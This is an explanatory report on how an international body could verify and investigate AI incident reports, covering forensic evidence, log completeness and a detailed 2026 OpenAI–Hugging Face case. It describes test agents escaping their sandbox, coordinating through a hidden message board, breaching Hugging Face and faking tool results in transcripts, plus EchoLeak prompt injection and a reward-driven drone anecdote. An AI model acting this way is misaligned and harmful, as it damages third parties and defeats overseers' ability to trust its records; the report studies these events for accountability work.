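# Investigation and verification powers for an international body handling AI incident reports

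## What does it mean to verify an AI incident report, and who can do it now?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm or to a serious breach of the system's limits. One example is a self-driving car injuring a pedestrian. Another is an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own, breaking out of the environment where its developer was testing it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

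AI incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a closed-door meeting of 36 experts in December 2025. One company or government usually holds the evidence, so others cannot check its account. Other fields have standing international bodies that can seek answers. The World Health Organization (WHO) can ask a government about a rumoured outbreak, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect nuclear sites. Whether a similar body could work for AI depends first on what it would have to find out.

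### Verification, investigation and attribution

Verification means checking whether a reported or rumoured event took place and whether an AI system was involved. Investigation means finding out how and why a verified event happened. Attribution means determining which person, company or state is responsible.

Confirming that an incident happened, that an AI was involved, what the AI was told to do and who instructed it takes different evidence, so a body may be able to confirm some of these and not others. Suppose a bank finds an intruder in its network. The bank can prove the break-in from its own server logs. The speed of the requests may suggest that an AI agent was involved, but the company that runs the model holds the agent's instructions and written reasoning. Only an intelligence service may know who gave the instructions, or nobody may.

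The cause of an incident can be hard to trace even when everyone cooperates. One firm trains a model, a second fine-tunes it, a third builds it into a product and a fourth deploys the product. Contracts typically bar these firms from seeing each other's data, according to The Future Society's summary. As a result, none of them can tell at which stage the fault arose, and each can plausibly blame another.

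Governments and experts also disagree on which events should count as incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, proposed a definition in 2024 after more than 18 months of deliberation, according to its *Name it to tame it*. The definition covers only actual harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". On this reading, an agent's escape from its test environment would be a hazard if it damaged nothing, although a body that wanted early warnings would want to hear of it. Definitions also differ on whether to include deliberate misuse of a system that works as designed, which describes most AI-assisted hacking.

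### Four kinds of doubtful report

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an outside party had got into its production systems, according to Rep. Casar's office. The same month OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and attacked the platform, according to a letter from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). When a developer discloses its own incident, there is seldom much doubt that the incident happened, because companies have little reason to invent an embarrassment. In this case Hugging Face had also found a break-in. It is less certain that such a disclosure is complete, because the developer holds the records. In a letter citing The New York Times, Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) objected that OpenAI had also dictated the terms of the outside audit.

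Verification is harder when a company accuses somebody else. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to spy on roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) put the AI's share of the tactical work at 80 to 90 percent and said that the company had validated "a handful of successful intrusions". The report did not name the targets or explain how Anthropic had identified the hackers, as The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted. A day after publication, at a regular Chinese Foreign Ministry press conference on November 14, 2025, spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the specifics and spoke of "groundless accusations".

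Outside experts complained too. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (network addresses, for instance) by which other defenders could recognise the same intruder. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared these privately with partners. He also gave some of the reasons for naming China:

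- The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups.
- The targets matched what Anthropic took to be the goals of China's Ministry of State Security.
- The operators mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

He said he could not reveal the rest. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose a major American model, whose developer was likely to notice.

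The private sharing addresses part of Beaumont's complaint, since some outsiders could look for the intrusions themselves. But it does little to help a third country decide whether to believe the attribution. Activity during office hours is consistent with a state employee, but also with a contractor or criminal in the same time zone. Anthropic also concedes that it can see only the use of Claude, so even a full release of its records would show what the accounts did but might provide only limited evidence of who was behind them.

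Other reports are retracted once someone questions them. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a summit of the Royal Aeronautical Society in Britain about a drone in a simulated test. As PolitiFact retells the story, the drone had been rewarded in training for destroying missile sites, so it attacked the operator who forbade a strike. After it was trained not to do that, it attacked the operator's communication tower. The account spread widely online. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* reports that on 2 June the society added a notice saying Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The correction is believable, but it relies on the word of Hamilton and the Air Force, and the story had embarrassed both. To confirm it, an outside body would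 have to show that no such test took place, which would require a complete list of the simulations the Air Force had run.

In the last kind of case, the event is real but AI's part in it is disputed. On 28 February 2026 an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed to a probable intelligence error on the target list. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed humans. According to Erfan's summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), Bloomberg in September quoted officials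 from the Pentagon's internal review who listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated satellite imagery and staffing cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the military's AI-enabled targeting system, had recommended the site.

These accounts may conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. If software proposed a target from stale data and a person approved it too quickly, both "human error" and "overreliance on AI" would be fair descriptions. The Pentagon's findings might settle the matter. Lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) noted that there was still no final accounting after more than 120 days. By 23 October, the UN mission had cited grounds to believe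 that the strike was a war crime, so an international body had reached a view on responsibility while the Pentagon's findings on the technical cause remained unpublished.

### The tools

International bodies have four main tools for cases like these. A request for clarification is a formal question to a government or company about a suspected event, usually with a deadline for the reply. A fact-finding mission collects evidence and interviews people, normally with the host state's consent. Access to records and models lets investigators read an AI system's logs or examine the system itself, either by agreement or because the law requires the holder to allow it. An expert panel weighs evidence that others have published or handed over.

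A request for clarification would probably have been enough for the drone story, where a plain answer from the Air Force removed most of the doubt. Such a request achieves little when the reply is a flat denial like China's, unless the body has other evidence to check it against.

### Who can check a report today

The OECD's public register, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, is based on news articles. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a commercial service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model from OpenAI filters out groups that seem unrelated to AI incidents, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and if these classifications disagree with the first label, the group gets the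 most common one. No step involves asking the company, the victim or the government what happened, and the OECD states that it "does not independently verify" what the articles say.

This is good enough for following trends but poor for settling a disputed case. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to end up as a separate event, so a correction published in the second week may never reach the entry it corrects. Reporters' errors also enter the monitor. CyberScoop reported that hackers used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had written of about 30 targets and a handful of successes. The monitor's language models can add further confusion. The machine-written summary at the top of the OECD's entry *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* describes models from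 OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all escaping and attacking outside platforms, "notably Hugging Face", but the entry's explanation of its own label names only OpenAI's models.

A legal duty to report at least obliges someone with inside knowledge to disclose it. Schwab and colleagues mapped such duties in twenty jurisdictions as of 30 July 2026, counting the EU as one and leaving out the United States and China. They looked for a body that receives the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. They found 27 provisions that impose or recommend reporting. Only three specify both a deadline and a consequence, and 19 specify no consequence. Eight jurisdictions have no reporting provision: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. In the sampled jurisdictions outside the EU, no provider of AI models or systems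 has a binding duty in force to report a serious AI incident. The duties that exist there mostly fall on others, as these examples from the survey show.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Binding, with fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Graduated schedule | Binding, with fines |
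| Brazil, judicial resolution | Public bodies, on generative AI in the courts | 72 hours | Binding, with corrective orders |
| India, 2026 intermediary rules | Online intermediaries, on offences that another law already makes reportable | None | Binding, with loss of legal immunity |
| South Korea, financial-sector guidelines | Financial companies | "Immediately" | Voluntary |

India and South Korea send reports through channels that predate AI. These channels still use their original reporting criteria, so an AI incident that involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not have to be reported, however severe it is. No instrument in the survey makes near-miss reporting mandatory or creates a body to compare reports from different companies.

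In the United States, the firmest rules are at state level. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects whistleblowers and requires developers to adopt safety frameworks and report "critical safety incidents". EU law has no direct counterpart to that category, so a developer may have to report an event in California but not in the EU, or the reverse. By September 2026, California's legislature had also advanced a framework for independent verification organisations, according to *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

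The federal government has fewer legal tools. Executive Order 14409 provides for what Sen. Warner's office (2026) calls a "voluntary pre-release review framework", which covers models before launch, not incidents. In September IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, thought the chance of Congress passing AI safety legislation before the November election might be remote. Members of Congress have mostly written letters. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its logs of the Hugging Face incident, and the company replied on 31 August without them, according to a second letter from Rep. Casar's office. Senator Josh Hawley then opened a subcommittee investigation, which Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) first reported. He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator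 is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Unlike a single member, a congressional committee can follow up with a subpoena. Courts, police and regulators can also compel evidence, though in general only inside their own country, and, as Minab shows, a state may investigate itself and withhold the result.

No international body can require a company or a government to hand over evidence simply because it concerns an AI incident. The OECD collects press reports. The national AI safety institutes, which cooperate in an international network, see models before release because developers let them, and The Future Society's summary describes them as technical support that governments deliberately left without enforcement powers. The UN's scientific panel on AI can assess evidence but cannot demand it. A body with some other mandate may still come across an AI incident, as the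 UN mission did at Minab. The campaigners behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines want an international body with the power to audit developers, but nobody has set one up.

The European Union is a regional exception. Its AI Office receives incident reports from the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models and has legal powers to demand documents and access from companies that offer models on the EU market. In the four cases, the office could today require OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions, but not the US Air Force, the Pentagon or the Chinese government.

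## What evidence shows whether an AI incident happened and what caused it?

The records that can confirm or contradict an account of an AI incident are spread among the victim, the firm that deployed the system and the organisation that trained the model (the developer). Some are lost as soon as the model finishes a request.

### Did anything happen?

The best starting point is usually a record that the developer does not control. When an AI agent breaks into a company's network, the company's servers log connections, logins and commands. The company's cloud provider may hold a second set of logs, possibly out of the intruder's reach. Together these can show that there was an intrusion, when it began and what the intruder accessed or changed. How long the logs last depends on each holder's settings, and an intruder may delete some of them. If the international body hears a rumour of an intrusion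 weeks later, its most urgent request may be for the company and its cloud provider to stop deleting logs.

A high request rate in such logs is only weak evidence that an AI sent the requests, because a person running an ordinary script can also send thousands a minute.

Some incidents leave no reliable record outside the developer. An agent that escapes its test environment and damages nothing may leave traces only on the developer's computers. Someone who received dangerous advice from a chatbot may have only a screenshot, which is easy to fake. In such cases, investigators need the developer's records even to confirm that the incident happened.

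### Which AI system was it?

The main evidence is the transcript, the record of one run of an agent, including its inputs, its actions and, where kept, its written reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined the traces left by OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer and relies on a language model, often an outside company's. They copied the computer's disk before and after each of a series of actions and compared the copies. The transcript was the richest source. It held the user's messages, any change of model during the session, and each use of a tool with the exact command and its result. If a victim's log shows the same unusual command at the same time, that strongly links the run to the incident.

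OpenClaw also writes separate runtime logs that record when each tool use starts and ends. If a tool use appears in these logs but not in the transcript, that suggests somebody has edited the transcript. This check may be available only briefly, because OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours the next time its logger starts. The transcripts last longer, because OpenClaw only renames the file when a user deletes a session.

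If the agent runs on a company's servers, that company or the model's developer holds the transcript. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. Under terms like these, the transcript of an incident nobody flagged could already be deleted when an inquiry opens two months later.

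Transcripts can also be wrong or incomplete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents in the Hugging Face incident faked some of the tool results in their own transcripts. Most of the transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity, and they gave no times for individual actions.

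An agent's written reasoning is a good lead on why it acted, but weak proof. Gruber and Hilgert found that the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries of the reasoning and withhold the full text. They also cite research in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers.

A transcript that names the model may not identify the exact version. Cloud providers may change the model behind an unchanged name, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), and OpenAI attaches a "system fingerprint" to replies to help customers notice. But the fingerprint comes from the company under investigation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call for "model version attestation", which they say the field still lacks. It would provide a timestamped link, which outsiders could verify, between a behaviour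 and the version and configuration that produced it.

### Why did it happen?

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of AI agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from training and design, and apply wherever the agent runs. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information in a particular run. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act. Ezell and colleagues use this label without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

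One incident can involve all three. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Copilot's filters did not catch the email, and the assistant had access to an inbox that any attacker could write to. The model then followed the instructions, but the public advisories do not show whether it mistook them for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Ezell and colleagues would want the reasoning traces to see how the model interpreted the email.

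They recommend that companies keep three categories of information for such questions:

- **Activity logs** cover everything that goes into and comes out of the model and the software around it. This includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's requests, the web pages the agent read, its reasoning and its actions.
- **System documentation and access** covers the exact version, its settings, how the developer trained it and what changed between versions. In severe cases it extends to the model itself.
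- **Tool information** covers which tools the agent had, how it got access to them, what state they were in and what errors occurred.

An incident report would contain only the less sensitive evidence, such as redacted logs and the version number. Companies would keep the rest for investigators who ask for it.

Prompts and change logs can quickly reveal the cause of some incidents. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change in the system prompt. In other cases, even a complete change log only narrows the possible causes, and investigators need experiments to identify the actual one. After an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI knew what it had changed but could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have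 combined to cause the problem.

Records of an agent's permissions show the limits of what it could have done. The user or firm that deploys the agent usually holds these records, and may have changed the settings since the incident. OpenClaw does not explicitly log which tools were available at a given moment, so investigators have to infer this from old configuration files and short-lived logs. It also does not permanently store the full text that the model received with each request.

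Training records are the most durable evidence, and normally only the developer has them. The Decoder reported that after the Hugging Face incident, METR urged that investigators ask whether specific training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR thought a full inquiry might take weeks or months. Even then, the cause may remain uncertain. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing a behaviour to particular training examples are often approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce, so they treat the results as indicators of a cause, not proof.

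### What each level of access allows

With black-box access, an investigator can only query a model and see its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals and records, such as logs and prompts. White-box access lets the investigator examine the model's weights in full. Weights are the numbers learned in training, and together with the code that runs them, they make up a working model.

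Sources define "white-box access" differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include training data, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says the term typically excludes it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) puts training and deployment records in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. An agreement that promises a body "white-box access" should therefore list the files it covers.

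Dehghantanha and Homayoun's process model sets out what an investigator can do at each level, in four phases.

| Phase | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Inputs, outputs, timing | Logs, prompts, tool records, document stores | All of these, plus weights and training data |
| Preservation | Save exchanges with times and the stated version | Copy logs, settings and document stores before they change | Take digital fingerprints of weights and datasets |
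| Analysis | Probe behaviour, or build a substitute model | Match logs, reconstruct attacks, replay the parts within reach | Compare weights with a known good version, trace behaviour to training data |
| Reporting | Behavioural findings, low confidence | Partial reconstruction, medium confidence | Account of the cause, high confidence |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate their scheme with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and makes an unauthorised transaction. The developer, with white-box access, links the steering to poisoned training examples. The firm has the logs and can show that a suspicious document in the assistant's store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved harmfully but not why, and by then the developer has updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun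 present the scheme as a starting point, and nobody has yet evaluated it across a set of real investigations.

The confidence ratings reflect what an investigator can technically establish and don't account for whether the investigator can be trusted. The investigator with white-box access is normally the developer, which may also have the most to lose from the findings. An international body would add most by getting similar access without that conflict of interest.

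*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that audits should require at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system. This makes sense for a model on sale today. Black-box access is less useful after an incident, because investigators would be querying whatever version the provider is running now, which may differ from the version involved.

### What to collect first

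Computer forensics has a long-standing rule that investigators should first collect whatever will disappear first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this "order of volatility" to AI, from the most to the least short-lived:

1. The working memory of the AI chips
2. The full text given to the model for a request
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. The memory of the host computer
5. Logs of requests and responses
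6. The document stores that the system searches
7. Saved records of an agent's actions, and its memory files
8. Model weights
9. Training data and the records of how the developer used them

The first three items are available only if someone set up recording before the incident, and even a fast investigation cannot make up for missing logs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point to the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to support automatic recording of events, although the Act's obligations take effect in stages.

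The people harmed by an incident can rarely reach the durable evidence near the bottom of the list, because the developer keeps it. Outside investigators may not be able to use it either. METR could not query the main model involved in the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. It would therefore help for an outside body to ask the developer to preserve the exact model version at the same time as the logs, even if negotiating access takes months.

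### Re-running the model

Investigators who have the weights and the original inputs can rerun the same version under the same conditions, changing one thing at a time. If the behaviour disappears whenever they remove a particular email from the input, the email is a likely cause. Logs alone can rarely show this. Investigators can run some of the same experiments through ordinary queries while the provider still offers the version, but if they hold the weights, they know that nobody has swapped the model.

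A language model's output can in principle be replayed exactly. The model writes in small units of text called tokens. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software typically picks one using a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random but repeats exactly from the same starting state. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains why this process can be repeatable. The same weights and input give the same probabilities, and the same generator state then gives the same token. That token joins the input for the next step, so the replay stays identical to the original run to the end.

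The argument assumes that the arithmetic is identical too, but on commercial servers it usually is not. Companies process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one ranks first.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect. The company asked an open model from the Qwen family to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at a setting that always takes the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company used software that kept batch size from affecting the arithmetic, all 1,000 responses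 were identical. That software was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, an improved version of it took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

This fix mostly helps with future incidents. If the provider was not using such software when the incident happened, installing it afterwards makes the re-runs match one another, but not necessarily the original output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the chips can also change the answers, especially in models that reason at length.

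Small differences between runs of an AI agent can grow. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent for which a few tokens determine whether it looks up an order or passes the case to a human. Each choice returns different information, so the runs diverge further. Websites and databases also change, so investigators have to replay the recorded responses instead of using live ones. Gruber and Hilgert held constant everything they could control, but still could not get OpenClaw to behave identically across runs. When asked to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks.

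If a re-run fails to reproduce the reported behaviour, investigators still cannot rule out that the model behaved that way, and a successful re-run shows only that it could have. Investigators learn more from repeated runs, because they can compare how often the behaviour appears under different conditions.

Investigators may also be able to test a transcript without reproducing the whole run. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports thousands of queries to OpenAI's service with fixed random seeds, the numbers that set the generator's starting state. The answers diverged at only a small number of token positions. Investigators could therefore feed a recorded text through the model and check, token by token, whether the model would probably have chosen the same tokens. A close match would support the claimed model version, but it would not rule out that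 someone had used the same model to produce a false transcript.

A model's weights do not show how the whole system behaved during an incident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025, all in the infrastructure around the models. One sent requests to the wrong servers, including 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from a compiler, which translates code for the chips, and its effects varied with factors such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic believed that this fault might also have affected Sonnet 4 but could not reproduce it there. Someone testing a perfect copy of the weights on a clean machine might have seen none of these problems. To find them, investigators would also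 need routing records, server settings and software versions.

### Are the records complete?

Suppose a bank's server log lists 40,000 requests from an intruder, and a developer hands over logs of the agent responsible that it says are complete. Investigators can draw requests at random from the bank's log and look for each one in the developer's logs. If a fraction *f* of the requests is missing from the developer's logs, each draw has a 1−*f* chance of matching. The chance that *n* draws all match, and investigators miss the gap, is (1−*f*)^*n*.

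Investigators need 59 draws for a 95% chance of catching the gap if 5% of the requests are missing, and 299 if 1% are. METR ran a check of this general kind with 100 messages in the Hugging Face case. A sample of that size would miss a 1% gap 37% of the time. The same formula applies to re-runs. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, investigators need 299 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

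Finding small gaps this way takes a lot of sampling. If the developer left out one short session containing 20 of the 40,000 requests, the formula gives almost 6,000 draws. Having a program compare every request would be simpler.

The calculation also assumes that the draws are random and that investigators can recognise a match. Clocks that disagree may hide a true match, and a missing request may have come from a second intruder, so investigators should seek an explanation for a failed match before anyone alleges concealment. The developer must also hand over its logs, or verifiably fix their contents, before it learns which requests the investigators have drawn, because otherwise it could fill in only those requests.

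Above all, the outside record must be independent of the developer and cover what the developer may have withheld. If the developer supplied both sets of logs, it could have removed the same events from each. The bank's log lists only what reached the bank, so every draw could match even if the developer withheld records of the agent's instructions, the hours it spent planning or its attack on a different bank.

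## What could outside investigators see in the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face case?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study its records of the incident, so the case shows how much investigators can learn when a developer invites them in and sets the terms.

### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, to measure how well two models could hack. Each agent received a program with a known vulnerability and had to exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the exploit worked. The agents ran in separate environments that were meant to be isolated, and they could install software only through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. One model was the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained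 to be persistent and to work with other agents, carried out most of the attack.

From 8 July, the agents left each other messages in Artifactory and used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. They found login credentials there that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they took over parts of the platform's production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, they ran code on 41 of the platform's dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. In its own analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

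The technical report also gives dates for what OpenAI had noticed, including several warning signs before the attack. The table combines these observations with Hugging Face's known actions.

| Date (2026) | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop. |
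| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that an intruder had gained administrator control of Artifactory. It fixed some flaws and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. |
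| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its own infrastructure. It saw no link to Hugging Face yet. |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence and found the link. |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role. |

For about a week, Hugging Face knew of an attack but not who was behind it, and OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face suspected an autonomous AI agent from the start, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and contacted the FBI before OpenAI made the connection.

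Neither company could have made the link as easily alone. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When they warned Hugging Face, it said it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account.

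If an international body had sent OpenAI a request for clarification on 17 July, asking whether its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company might have said no in good faith. Some of its staff had seen parts of the pattern weeks earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the message board meant. A request would have been more useful if it had included evidence such as the server name or the stolen credentials, because OpenAI could have searched its own logs for them. The body would first have needed Hugging Face's cooperation to include that evidence.

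### The terms of the investigation

On 28 July METR published a framework for investigating misbehaviour by AI agents. It called for independent researchers to lead such investigations, or at least to review them in depth. The next day METR agreed with OpenAI on a much narrower inquiry. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR would work at OpenAI's offices for two days with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for six days in total.

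The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions, six of which resembled questions in METR's framework. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The company had an obvious interest in the answer, but the question was reasonable and the answer was informative.

| What METR's framework asks for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
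| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| For deeper inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Out of scope |

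OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the research model either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it ruled out the experiments that could best have tested the cause, such as giving the model the same environment with only solvable tasks. According to the technical report, OpenAI moved the model's weights to restricted storage, so such experiments might still be possible in a secure setting.

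The investigators could not search OpenAI's infrastructure for data, so they had to ask OpenAI to assemble datasets for them. It helped that OpenAI supplied more data on several occasions, but investigators can only request records that they know or guess exist.

OpenAI also determined which dates outside investigators could examine. News coverage often dated the incident to the week of 7 to 13 July, as did *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). It formally began on 26 June, when an agent first gained administrator access to Artifactory, but METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI switched to a new Artifactory server that day and said the switch had erased the earlier messages. METR had to accept OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing from the period between 26 June and 6 July. According to the technical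 report, OpenAI preserved the old server's storage, so the earlier messages may still exist.

OpenAI said it chose 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. This excluded the events of 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster in OpenAI's cloud. Some of those agents ran on a different unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's next release, GPT-6 Astra. Outside investigators would have wanted to examine this closely because it bears on whether the problem was limited to one research model.

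OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. METR's private report had contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published report to thirty, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details of how the research model was trained and how large the agents' budgets were. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important. METR stated that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, but they know that somebody outside the company has seen the unredacted version.

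### How complete were the records?

On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received another 200 or so, along with a full copy of the main message board late on the last day. The copy contained about 1.2 million entries, which METR later pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was.

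METR then proposed a broader set of data that would settle the matter, but said it would go ahead without it if the report described the gap. OpenAI chose the second option, which was faster. On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those to a transcript it had. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 attack-related messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

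So after two visits, the investigators had still not seen most of the attack. OpenAI invited them back for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it had selected them with a simple search for every ExploitGym agent that had touched the main message board. METR repeated its check with a new sample of 100 messages:

- For 93 messages, it found the exact action that had written the message.
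- For six, it found the responsible agent but not the action, mostly because part of the transcript was missing.
- For one, it found nothing.

METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. Because the sample was only 100 messages, the share METR could match to an exact action could plausibly be between about 86% and 97%, if its tracing was accurate. This was still a great improvement on 30%, and METR reached a similar estimate of the gaps by calculating how much activity was lost when the agents' environments reset.

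However, this check could miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the main board, because OpenAI found the transcripts by searching for agents that used that board, and METR tested them against messages from the same board. METR found some communication through other channels, but its scans suggested that this was a small minority. The transcripts and the messages also both came from OpenAI, so Hugging Face's log of the attack would have been a better comparison.

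The copy of the message board may also be imperfect. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had obtained the permissions needed to edit or delete messages. METR thought the agents were unlikely to have changed much, but it had no transcripts from that day to check.

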